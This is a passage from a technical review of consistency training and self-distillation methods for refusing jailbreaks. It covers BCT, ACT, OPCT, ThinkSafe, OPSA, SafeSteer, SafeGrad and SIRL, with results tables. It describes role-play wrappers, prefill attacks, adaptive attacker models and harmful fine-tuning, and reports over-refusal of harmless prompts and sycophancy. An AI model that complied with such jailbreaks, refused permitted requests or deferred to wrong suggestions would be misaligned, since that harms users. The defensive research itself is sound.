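L_BCT = −Σ ln π(yₜ | x_wrapped, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), with y sampled from π₀(· | x_clean).

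π₀ is the model before training and π is the model during training. The loss is the same as in ordinary refusal training, and only the source of the refusal y differs. Irpan and colleagues use the name consistency training only when the model being trained generated the targets itself. They sample the targets once, before training starts, whereas on-policy methods keep scoring new outputs from the model as it changes.

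Every pair that passes the filter ends in a refusal, so the jailbreak training set contains no harmless prompts with helpful answers.

### ACT: matching internal activations

Irpan and colleagues also introduce activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the model's internal state on the two prompts rather than its answers. At each token position, the model carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The values after a given layer are that layer's activations.

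Before training anything, they tested whether matching these activations would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. As the model processed each prompt, they overwrote its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the intervention. Overwriting a single layer in the middle of the network raised this to only 65%, so they decided to match all layers.

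Nobody can do this to a deployed model, because it requires having the clean version of whatever the user typed. ACT instead trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself. The loss is

L_ACT = average over l and t of ‖h(x_wrapped)[l, t] − sg(h₀(x_clean)[l, t])‖²,

where l is the layer, t the token position, h the activations of the model in training and h₀ those of the model with its initial weights. The double bars with the square stand for the squared L2 distance, the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. If the clean activations were (1, 0) and the wrapped ones (0.4, 0.8), the loss would be 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If training moved the wrapped ones to (0.9, 0.1), it would be 0.02.

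The letters sg stand for stop-gradient, which means that training treats the clean activations as fixed numbers. Without a fixed target, training could also reduce the distance by making the model process the plain phishing request more like the film scene, which would weaken the refusal that the method relies on.

Two prompts of different lengths don't line up token by token, so the developer also has to choose which positions to compare. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match activations at every position, the model's behaviour diverged, so they restricted the loss to the longest run of tokens that both prompts end with. If the wrapper comes before the request, this shared ending includes the whole request. If the wrapper comes after, or if the jailbreak rephrases the request, the shared ending is little more than the markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. ACT should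 therefore be weaker against jailbreaks that add text at the end, as Irpan and colleagues expected, but they report that it still reduced the success of such attacks.

Unlike circuit breakers, ACT specifies a target for the internal representations, which is the model's state when it reads the plain request. It also doesn't train on answers, so it has none that could become outdated.

### The jailbreak experiment

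Irpan and colleagues trained five models: Gemma 2 (2 and 27 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion), and Google's commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step thinking turned off. The filter left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. They compared BCT and ACT with two baselines.

One baseline used the same prompts with refusals from the previous generation of model, so Gemma 3 learned from Gemma 2's answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Gemini 2.0 Flash's. A second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training. The better answer was the model's refusal of the clean prompt, and the worse one was its answer to the wrapped prompt. DPO thus learns from the same source as BCT, and Irpan and colleagues call it a variant of BCT. They also tried negative preference optimisation, which uses only the bad answers, but couldn't get it to work and left it out.

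The experiment compares fresh answers with older ones, and different ways of using the fresh ones. It doesn't compare the aligned model with human or rule-based labels, because no baseline used a labelled dataset such as WildJailbreak.

For the attack tests, they applied a mixture of familiar and new jailbreaks to ClearHarm, which gave 1,068 prompts, and took 2,040 prompts from the harmful jailbreaks in WildGuard's test set. To measure over-refusal, they used 86 prompts from XSTest and 105 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

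| Training | ClearHarm: attacks that succeeded | WildGuard: attacks that succeeded | XSTest: harmless prompts answered | WildJailbreak: harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

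Averaged over the two attack sets, BCT cut the attack success rate from about 57.5% to 5.7%, while ACT cut it to 38.1%. Both methods also reduced the share of harmless prompts the model answered, from about 94% to 75.5% with BCT and 88.3% with ACT. BCT is clearly the stronger defence here, but with it the model went from almost never refusing WildJailbreak's harmless prompts to refusing more than a quarter of them.

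Part of this loss comes from how Irpan and colleagues chose which run to report. They trained each model with several learning rates and selected the run with the best harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness on separate validation sets, HarmBench and OR-Bench. Some other BCT runs protected less but also caused fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues also left out the harmless examples that developers normally mix into refusal training, because they wanted to compare the methods in isolation. They expect including such examples to solve the problem, which is plausible because adding the harmless half of WildJailbreak almost eliminated mistaken refusals in the results reported earlier.

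The next table shows results for the Gemma models, with two average percentages in each cell. The first is the attack success rate over the two attack sets, and the second is the share of harmless prompts answered over the other two sets.

| Model | None | Older model's answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47 / 83 | not run | 12 / 76 | 19 / 82 | 9 / 80 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58 / 84 | not run | 8 / 81 | 19 / 85 | 10 / 81 |
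| Gemma 3 4B | 70 / 94 | 11 / 83 | 22 / 89 | 58 / 95 | 27 / 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66 / 95 | 12 / 77 | 10 / 81 | 48 / 97 | 15 / 91 |

BCT made Gemini much less helpful, but on the Gemma models it reduced the share of harmless prompts answered by only about 3 to 5 percentage points. ACT prevented more than half of the previously successful attacks on both Gemma 2 models, with almost no loss of helpfulness, but did little on Gemma 3 4B. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT makes a model recognise unsafe prompts with few false alarms but many misses.

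The figures for harmless prompts are less certain than those for attacks. The two sets of harmless prompts contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so a single answer moves the result by about one percentage point. ACT's 8-point drop on XSTest for Gemini is a difference of seven prompts, and the 95% confidence intervals before and after training overlap. Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the answers throughout. Irpan and colleagues checked a sample of its verdicts against their own labels, deliberately choosing hard cases. They agreed with 91% of 80 verdicts about unsafe answers but only 79% of 104 verdicts about mistaken refusals. The judge did not distinguish helpful answers from useless ones.

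The two methods also produce different refusals. After BCT, Gemini tended to decline directly and rather uniformly. After ACT, its refusals included more explanation, and it more often played the role the jailbreak assigned it while leaving out anything useful. Both count as successes if the judge checks only for harmful content, but a developer who wants a particular tone may not find both acceptable.

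### Did fresh answers beat old ones?

The experiment above didn't test specification staleness, since nobody in the study changed a policy and measured the effect. In their post about the paper, Irpan, Turner and colleagues describe the ability to follow policy changes as a powerful advantage that their experiments don't capture. The claim follows from the design, because freshly sampled targets reflect the current model.

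Irpan and colleagues tested capability staleness, with mixed results. The best evidence for it comes from a separate experiment on sycophancy, in which the user suggests a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. For the stale condition, they reused the answers that GPT-3.5 had written for Chua and colleagues. After training on them, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. It also became slightly more sycophantic, avoiding the user's wrong suggestion 81.4% of the time, down from 86.0%. When trained with BCT on its own fresh answers, it scored 89.1% on MMLU and avoided the suggestion 89.2% of the time. BCT also matched or beat training on the old answers for every Gemma model.

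But GPT-3.5 was several generations behind Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the jailbreak experiment the older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was only one generation behind, and training on its answers sometimes worked better. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 87.5% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts after training on the older model's refusals, compared with 73.1% after BCT, and each figure lies outside the other's confidence interval. But training on the old refusals also let more attacks through (12.6% on average, against 5.7% after BCT).

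The harmonic mean of attacks resisted and harmless prompts answered combines both results, and is the kind of score Irpan and colleagues used to choose their runs. On the test results, the old answers score higher for Gemini (86 to 84) and Gemma 3 4B (86 to 80), while BCT scores higher for Gemma 3 27B (88 to 82). The gap for Gemini is too small to mean much with so few harmless prompts, but the scores show no general penalty for using the previous generation's refusals.

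There is some sign of one in the MMLU scores. Models trained on the old refusals scored lower than those trained with BCT, by 1.6 points for each Gemma 3 model and 0.5 for Gemini. The differences are small, and the confidence intervals overlap for Gemma 3 4B and Gemini.

Training Gemma 3 on Gemma 2's old answers made it more cautious than BCT did, with fewer successful attacks and more mistaken refusals. This may be because Gemma 2 was itself more cautious. Before any of this training, Gemma 2 answered 70 to 74% of the XSTest prompts, while Gemma 3 answered 90 to 93%. If Gemma 3 picked up some of that caution from Gemma 2's refusals, the result is closer to specification staleness than to a loss of ability. Irpan and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they suggest that a gap of one model generation may be too small to do damage.

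### BCT or ACT

Irpan and colleagues recommend BCT, partly because it doesn't need access to a model's internal activations and is therefore easier to add to existing training. They had expected either that training a model to have consistent activations would be too difficult or that ACT would clearly outperform BCT, because its loss constrains the model more directly. They acknowledge that this expectation was wrong. The two methods performed about equally on sycophancy. For instance, Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT.

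BCT and ACT score similarly but change the model's internals differently. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and ACT hardly reduced BCT's loss. A model can evidently learn to give the same answer to two prompts without processing them alike. Training Gemini with both losses at once gave nearly the same result as BCT alone, with 6.6% of attacks succeeding and 75.7% of harmless prompts answered. Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT's much larger gradient outweighed ACT's.

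Later work has put the ranking in doubt. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) tested both methods on five models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Each model was trained on about 100 jailbreak pairs. Both methods worked well against a fixed set of attacks. When the attacker could learn from the defended model's responses, ACT held up better on most of the models, though it lowered MMLU scores by a few points.

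Their explanation is based on where each loss applies. In a reasoning model, BCT's target includes the whole chain of reasoning as well as the refusal. ACT acts on about six tokens, the markers just before the reasoning begins. Shah and colleagues tested the difference by replacing each trained model's reasoning with reasoning in which the untrained model had concluded that it should comply. Models trained with BCT often then gave the harmful answer, while models trained with ACT continued to refuse. Irpan and colleagues had switched Gemini's thinking off, so their experiment couldn't have revealed this weakness. Shah and colleagues also added harmless prompts to the training, each paired with itself, so that the same loss kept the model close to its original behaviour on them. This recovered some of the lost usefulness, especially for BCT.

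*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that BCT training on jailbreaks did not make Gemma 3 27B more resistant to ClearHarm attacks, which succeeded 49% of the time before training and 51% after. In Irpan and colleagues' experiment, BCT cut the ClearHarm rate for a model of the same name and size from 76.4% to 11.0%. The untrained models' rates differ so much that the two teams must have used different attacks or judged them differently. Their training methods also differed, since Gautam and colleagues fitted small add-on matrices and left the original weights unchanged. These differences don't fully explain why BCT worked in only one of the experiments, and the 2.9% figure for Gemini shouldn't be taken as typical of BCT.

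Across their five open models, Gautam and colleagues got the best jailbreak results from methods that match internal states. ACT was one of these, and a new variant that matches the model's attention patterns did about equally well. BCT did best against attacks that supply the opening words of the model's answer, which exploit a weakness that Qi and colleagues had traced to shallow safety training. After BCT, these openings no longer made the two models tested more likely to comply. ACT has almost nothing to train on here, because a language model reads from left to right. Words placed after the prompt can't change the model's activations on the prompt, so the distance ACT is meant to reduce is already close to zero before training.

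### Consistently unsafe models

BCT and ACT both rely on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that, where it doesn't, training can make the model consistently unsafe. For example, the model from the previous section helps users set up illegal betting sites. If a developer wrapped that request in a role-play frame and trained for consistency without a filter, the model would learn to help inside the frame too, even where the frame had previously made it refuse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studies faults of this kind. In the jailbreak experiment, the filter guarded against reinforcing such faults by discarding every pair in which the model had complied with the plain request. But the model learns nothing from discarded pairs, so it would still have helped with the plain betting-site request.

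A model may also learn to ignore too much. Chua and colleagues tested their trained model on tasks where the user deliberately asks it to repeat a mistake, and its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. It still followed ordinary instructions as well as the original model did, at least when half of the training data consisted of ordinary instructions. Irpan and colleagues warn that their tests for such damage were not exhaustive, and that consistency training may harm a model's attention to detail more than their data suggest.

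## Frozen copies and self-confidence as training signals

BCT trains only on answers that are refusals from the first word. Like the ordinary refusal training that Qi and colleagues studied, it therefore doesn't teach a model what to do once it has already opened the film scene with a title and a setting, and using fresher refusals doesn't fix this.

In several papers from 2026, the model therefore writes its own answer to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy scores it. Once the model stops opening with a film title, this on-policy training acts only on the mistakes that remain.

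### OPCT, token by token

Han and colleagues call their method on-policy consistency training (OPCT). The student and the teacher start as the same model, and only the student changes. For the phishing example, one training step runs as follows:

1. The student reads the request for a film scene and writes several answers (three or eight in the jailbreak experiment, depending on the model).
2. The teacher reads the plain request followed by each of the student's answers, and assigns a probability to every token in them. It writes nothing itself.
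3. The training procedure compares the two models' probabilities for each token and adjusts the student.

The score for the token at position t is

δₜ = ln π(yₜ | x_wrapped, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − ln π₀(yₜ | x_clean, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the student and π₀ the frozen teacher. Added up over an answer and averaged over the student's answers, these scores give the reverse KL divergence.

In the refuse-or-comply example, a sampled "comply" scored 2.77 and a sampled "refuse" scored −1.56. Training makes answers with positive scores less likely and answers with negative scores more likely, so both samples move the student towards refusing. Both scores are zero when the student refuses as often as the teacher, and their signs reverse if it refuses more often.

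Scores can differ greatly between the tokens of an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student gives the opening word "Title" a probability of 0.5, while the teacher, having read only the plain phishing request, gives it 0.001. The score for that word is ln(0.5/0.001) = 6.2. A few lines into the scene, the student might give the next word 0.7 and the teacher 0.6, because the teacher is now continuing a scene too. The score there is only ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.15. The correction therefore falls mainly on the point where the answer goes wrong.

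Sampling from the student works poorly when good answers are rare. If the student refuses only 1% of the time, a set of eight samples has about an 8% chance of containing a refusal. As refusals become rarer, the on-policy signal, reverse KL divergence, also pulls less on the student's log-odds of refusing, while a fixed refusal used as a label pulls more. When the refusal rate drops from 20% to 1%, the pull from reverse KL falls from 0.69 to 0.07 and the pull from the label rises from 0.80 to 0.99.

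### Fixed jailbreaks and an attacker that learns

Han and colleagues trained three open models on their 100 HarmBench requests, each paired with one role-play jailbreak. They also trained the same models with BCT as a baseline, then ran two tests on the held-back requests.

The first used one ready-made role-play jailbreak per request. The second used a 7-billion-parameter attacker model, trained with reinforcement learning against each defended model separately. It trained on 15 requests and then ran attacks for 83 others, with eight sessions of five rounds per request. Within a session, it could read the defended model's previous replies and their scores. A request counted as broken if any of the 40 attempts succeeded.

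The table gives the results, along with scores on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and IFEval (following exact instructions). All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Fixed jailbreaks that succeeded | Requests broken by the learning attacker | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 31.6 | 95 | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
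| Qwen3-4B, BCT | 0.0 | 16.9 | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, OPCT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 37.8 | 100 | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, BCT | 4.1 | 12.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, OPCT | 0.0 | 1.2 | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, none | 36.2 | 94 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, BCT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, OPCT | 1.1 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

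The two methods perform almost equally against the fixed jailbreaks. They differ more against the learning attacker, at least on the Qwen models, but the paper contradicts itself about how well BCT held up. In the abstract, 87% is BCT's average defence rate, but in the introduction it is the attacker's success rate against BCT. The results section reports an average attack success rate of 5%, with roughly 12% on Qwen3-4B and 4% on Qwen3-8B. The table uses the appendix's figures of 16.9%, 12.0% and 0.0%, which average 9.6%, a defence rate of about 90%.

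The introduction's figure is almost certainly a mistake, since the other three all show BCT stopping most attacks. The appendix is the best source because it gives the number of requests and the confidence intervals. Its figures show OPCT beating BCT on both Qwen models, with intervals that don't overlap. OPCT would still beat BCT if any of the other figures were right, but the margin would be different.

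The tie on gpt-oss-20b means little. After BCT, this model solved 6.8% of the mathematics problems, down from 90.6%, so its perfect resistance may come more from general damage than from any understanding of jailbreaks. BCT does not have to do this much damage. Han and colleagues ran it with ten times OPCT's learning rate and went through the same 100 examples five to nine times, whereas Irpan and colleagues made a single pass through about a thousand. Gentler settings might have narrowed the gap in ability, robustness or both.

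Despite the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title, OPCT lowered GPQA by 19 points and MATH-500 by nearly 22 on Qwen3-8B, and IFEval by 16 on Qwen3-4B. Its three jailbreak runs took about 16 hours, compared with 0.3 hours for BCT, though on partly different hardware. Han and colleagues write that BCT made gpt-oss-20b refuse far more harmless requests than OPCT did, but they give no over-refusal rates for the models trained on jailbreaks.

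### Sycophancy and missing warnings

The sycophancy experiment used far more data, with 14,222 pairs of multiple-choice questions for training and 6,000 for testing. In each pair, the wrapped version suggests a wrong answer. Averaged over three models, the share of answers that followed the suggestion was 15.4% before training, 11.2% after training on fixed answers and 8.1% after OPCT.

In one of the printed examples, the user asks which of four factors raises the risk of lung cancer and adds that a leading expert favours a wrong option. After training on fixed answers, Qwen3-8B recalled the relevant medical study and identified the right option, but then chose the expert's. After OPCT, it cited the same study and kept to the right option. The model could evidently identify the right option in both cases, and the training changed whether it chose that option under pressure.

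In a third experiment, Han and colleagues reversed the roles of the two prompts. The student gets an ordinary question, such as how to cool an unventilated storage room with dry ice. The teacher gets the same question with a relevant safety fact added to its instructions, such as that dry ice needs ventilation. Training moves the student towards giving the warning without the reminder. They trained on subjects such as medicines and chemicals and tested on animals, children and the outdoors. OPCT did better than training on fixed answers on two models and about equally well on the third. On Llama 3.1 8B it also increased refusals of harmless questions, lowering the score for answering them from 0.89 to 0.81.

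The target in this experiment still comes from a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, but the safety facts come from health and safety authorities. The developer puts these facts in the teacher's prompt instead of in a label. The same method helps with models that don't refuse plain harmful requests, where the clean prompt alone gives the teacher no advantage.

### ThinkSafe: refusals written to order

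Many reasoning models comply with harmful requests because training them to reason can weaken their earlier safety training. Further safety training can restore the refusals but may weaken the reasoning, a loss researchers call the safety tax. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, start from the hypothesis that such a model can still recognise harm even when it complies. They put an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes its reasoning and refusal, and a guard classifier, Llama Guard 3, removes any answer it marks as unsafe. The model also answers harmless requests, without the instruction. It is then trained to give all the remaining answers without the instruction.

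Lee and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for using the model's own refusals. Let α be the share of a model's answers to a request that the guard accepts, and let p⁺ be the model's distribution over those accepted answers. For any other distribution r over accepted answers,

KL(r‖p₀) = −ln α + KL(r‖p⁺),

where p₀ is the original model. The first term is the unavoidable price of giving up the rejected answers. The second is zero only when r equals p⁺, so the model's own accepted answers are the safe target closest to what it already does.

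For example, suppose the model gives a brief refusal with probability 0.06, a long one with probability 0.02 and a harmful answer the rest of the time. Then α is 0.08, and the smallest possible change to the distribution is 2.53. Keeping the two refusals in their original ratio of three to one adds nothing to this, while a teacher that used them equally often would add 0.14. The instruction to refuse can also change the ratio, so ThinkSafe's targets for harmful requests are close to the optimum only if the instruction changes it little. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the smallest change to the distribution does not guarantee the least damage to reasoning.

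The instruction matters because filtering alone keeps mostly requests the model already handles well. Lee and colleagues tried sampling five answers per request without the instruction and keeping the request only if the guard accepted all five. A request that the model handles safely half the time passes this filter only 3% of the time. On Qwen3-8B, the average failure rate across four safety tests was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training with this filter and 4.5% with ThinkSafe. Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak experiment avoids this problem because its filter keeps only cases where the model fails on the wrapped prompt.

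### OPSA and the teacher's private instruction

ThinkSafe still trains on fixed answers. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, keep the instruction but give it only to a frozen teacher that scores the student's current answers. Their method, OPSA, minimises

Σ D(π₀(· | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)), with y sampled from π(· | x),

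where c is the instruction and the sum runs over the tokens of the student's answer. D is the average of the forward and reverse KL divergences. OPCT scores only the token that the student chose, while OPSA compares the two models' probabilities across the possible next tokens.

The teacher receives one of two instructions. For a harmful request, it must refuse briefly, without offering a safer version or an academic discussion. For a harmless one, it must help without adding disclaimers. OPSA therefore needs no prewritten answers, but every training prompt must be labelled as harmful or harmless to determine which instruction the teacher receives. If a harmless request were mislabelled, the teacher would be told to refuse it.

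To choose the instruction for harmful requests, Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidates and measured each one's teacher flip rate before any training:

TFR(c) = share of harmful requests for which the model's answer is unsafe without c and safe with c.

If a model answers 80 of 100 harmful requests unsafely, and an instruction turns 70 of those answers into safe ones, the rate is 70%. A model that already refuses 90 of the 100 can't score above 10%, so the rate is useful for comparing instructions on one model but not for comparing models.

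Fu and colleagues then trained three small models with each of three instructions. On Qwen3-0.6B, the weakest instruction had a flip rate of 11%, and the trained model still gave harmful answers to 73% of HarmBench requests. The strongest had a flip rate of 77.5%, and harmful answers fell to 5.1% after training. Harm fell as the flip rate rose on all three models. Three instructions are too few to establish a general rule, but the differences are large and give a clear reason why training with a weakly worded instruction works poorly.

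The paper's appendix shows that over-refusal rose correspondingly, although the paper says it did not. On Qwen3-0.6B, refusals of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts rose from 0.3% with the weakest instruction to 23.5% with the strongest, and on Qwen3-1.7B they rose from 0% to 19.0%. A developer can't detect this from the flip rate, which counts only harmful requests.

### Corrections in the first few tokens

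Fu and colleagues also measured how much the teacher's predictions differ from the model's at each token, using 500 answers that the untrained Qwen3-0.6B had given to harmful requests. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was greatest on words that begin a helpful answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", and on markers of structured text such as "Title". ThinkSafe's training removed much of the divergence on the opening words but less of it on the structural markers.

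They interpret this as evidence that the decision to refuse or comply comes early, and that training on fixed answers wastes effort by weighting every token equally. The divergence could also shrink because a teacher that has to continue harmful text may itself stop favouring refusal after a few lines, even though the text is still harmful. In that case, OPSA's training would be as shallow as the safety training that Qi and colleagues criticised.

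OPSA defended well against attacks that supply the opening words of an answer. These attacks succeeded 13.0% of the time on the original Qwen3-8B, 0.2% after ThinkSafe and never after OPSA. On a distilled 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 26.6%, 8.2% and 0.4%. This is probably because the student itself writes harmful openings early in OPSA training, so the teacher's corrections cover the words that follow them, whereas fixed refusals contain no such openings.

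### How much OPSA gains over ThinkSafe

For the main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained five reasoning models with each method, using prompts from the same collection. The safety score is 100 minus the average of five failure rates, three for harmful answers and two for over-refusal. The reasoning score is the average score on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Each cell gives the safety score, then the reasoning score.

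| Model | Before training | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 / 51.7 | 82.7 / 44.3 | 88.2 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 / 71.4 | 89.9 / 67.8 | 92.9 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 / 84.0 | 96.1 / 83.3 | 96.4 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 / 61.2 | 69.2 / 57.6 | 78.1 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 / 73.0 | 90.8 / 71.1 | 93.1 / 71.8 |

OPSA is ahead in every row, by an average of 4.0 points for safety and 3.0 for reasoning, but the individual results are uneven. On Qwen3-1.7B, OPSA refused 20.8% of one set of harmless prompts, compared with 7.6% for ThinkSafe. On Qwen3-8B, it gave harmful answers slightly more often. Much of the reasoning gain comes from one programming test, where OPSA led by an average of 8.7 points, compared with about one point on the two mathematics tests.

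The methods differ both in whose answers they train on and in the instructions they use for harmless requests. OPSA instructs its teacher to help with these requests, while ThinkSafe samples its harmless answers without such an instruction. OPSA's instruction could account for some of the difference in over-refusal.

Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-0.6B and reached a different conclusion. Their on-policy version had an average failure rate of 28.9% and a reasoning score of 45.7, compared with 29.65% and 43.97 for ThinkSafe. But it took 37.2 hours, while ThinkSafe took 3.05, including the time to generate its data. When they added a KL penalty to ThinkSafe to keep the model close to its original behaviour on harmless requests, the failure rate fell to 26.4% and the reasoning score rose to 45.5, in 3.45 hours.

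Lee and colleagues trained small add-on matrices and gave their on-policy teacher the same simple instruction as ThinkSafe. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, trained all the weights and searched for a strong instruction. If the flip rate matters as much as their results suggest, the weaker instruction may explain why on-policy training gained so little in the earlier paper. A developer with limited computing power would still have good reason to try ThinkSafe with the KL penalty first.

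Against attacks that change the prompt, OPSA's advantage is less consistent. Fu and colleagues tested four families of attack on the five models, and OPSA had the lower average attack success rate in 13 of the 20 comparisons. It did worse than ThinkSafe on three models when an attacking model kept rewriting its prompt in response to the target's replies. On Qwen3-8B, the average success rate of human-written jailbreaks fell only from 1.4% to 0.7%, but the share of harmful requests for which at least one of them worked fell from 90.6% to 61.6%. The remaining 61.6% is the more worrying figure because an attacker can try many templates.

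### SafeSteer: a teacher that refuses everything

A safety instruction in the prompt may not make a teacher refuse reliably. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) creates its teacher by changing the model's internal activations. It compares the activations for 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find a refusal direction, a list of numbers that separates the two groups. Adding this direction at one layer, for every token, makes the model refuse. Over seven tests, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers in an average of 4.46% of cases with only a safety instruction, and 0.00% with the refusal direction.

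This teacher refuses harmless requests as well, so copying it wholesale would ruin the student. Li and colleagues limit the damage by training only on harmful requests, 100 of them, and by comparing the two models on just 50 tokens. To pick the tokens, they let the steered model refuse harmless requests and look at the first five or seven positions of each refusal. At each position, the 200 tokens whose probability the steering raises most receive a vote, and the 50 with the most votes form the set S. It includes words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and words that justify one, such as "illegal". The loss at each position of the student's answer is

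Σ π(v) ln [π(v) / π_steered(v)], summed over the tokens v in S.

Because the sum leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, it is not a true divergence and may not be lowest when the two models agree. For a single token to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.9, the loss is zero when the student matches it, but −0.33 when the student gives it 0.33. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the student to refuse less than the teacher does, which may partly explain why the method spares other abilities. When Li and colleagues restored a true divergence by rescaling the probabilities within S to add up to one, three of the four models became safer, but all four lost some general ability, by up to 4.8 points.

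The average attack success rate fell from 4.59% to 1.48% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.75% to 3.54% on Llama 3 8B. Qwen2.5-7B's general ability score rose slightly, from 68.9 to 69.2. The seven tests use fixed lists of harmful requests and red-team questions, most of which the original models already refused, so they provide little evidence of how well the models would resist a determined attacker.

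The method can easily go wrong, as it did when Li and colleagues picked the tokens from answers written by the ordinary Llama 3 8B, without steering. The set S filled up with line breaks and other formatting. Training on it raised the attack success rate on one test from 1% to 75%, because the student learned to insert blank lines instead of refusing.

### The frozen model as an anchor

In all the methods so far, the developer controls the training data. Many companies also let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's refusals. A frozen copy of the aligned model can then serve as a reference for preserving those refusals while the model learns the customer's task.

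Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe a method of this kind called SafeGrad. Each training step involves two gradients, which give the directions in which the two losses increase fastest. The gradient g_task comes from the customer's data. The gradient g_safe comes from a KL loss that measures how far the model's behaviour on safety prompts has moved from that of the frozen copy. When the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, SafeGrad replaces the customer's gradient with

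g_task − [(g_task · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe.

Suppose that g_safe is (0, 1) and g_task, the customer's gradient, is (3, −1). Following g_task would improve performance on the customer's task but increase the safety loss. The dot product is −1, so the formula changes g_task to (3, 0). This removes the part of the update that would have weakened the model's refusals, and the model still learns the task. If the dot product is positive, SafeGrad leaves g_task unchanged.

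Yi and colleagues report that earlier defences fail quickly as the share of harmful examples in the customer's data grows, while SafeGrad keeps the model safe at high shares without hurting task performance. The KL loss helps because the frozen model's probabilities carry more information per prompt than a single written refusal. But the geometry protects only against small steps, and only on behaviour that the safety prompts cover. A harmful example on a subject the prompts don't cover may produce a gradient with no conflict to detect.

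Ref-Teacher, which Ham and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the reference model for a second purpose. They argue that an aligned model is a poor starting point for learning a customer's task, so they fine-tune the base model instead, guided by a separate aligned teacher. The teacher filters harmful prompts out of the customer's data and provides the targets from which the base model learns to refuse. They report fewer harmful outputs and higher accuracy on customers' tasks. But both safeguards depend on the teacher, so if it fails to detect a kind of harm, it neither removes those examples nor teaches the base model to refuse them.

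### Confidence as a reward

A frozen copy is still a second model that has to behave better than the student. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen and colleagues (2025) train without a second model. They observed that aligned models tend to be confident when they refuse harmful requests and less certain when they write dangerous content. Their method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL), turns that difference into a reward.

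It measures confidence by entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens:

Hₜ = −Σ π(v) ln π(v), summed over the vocabulary at position t.

An answer gets a higher reward when its average entropy is lower. A split of 0.95 and 0.05, as in the refuse-or-comply example, has an entropy of 0.20, while four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39. If most positions in a refusal were like the first case and most positions in a film scene were like the second, the refusal would get the higher reward, and reinforcement learning would make refusals more frequent without anyone having to label either answer as harmful.

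Shen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on 15,000 unlabelled prompts. They report that the models resisted at least 89% of attacks across more than 20 jailbreak methods, including adaptive ones, and kept their performance in mathematics, programming and conversation. If those results hold elsewhere, a model's own uncertainty contains a good deal of usable information about safety.

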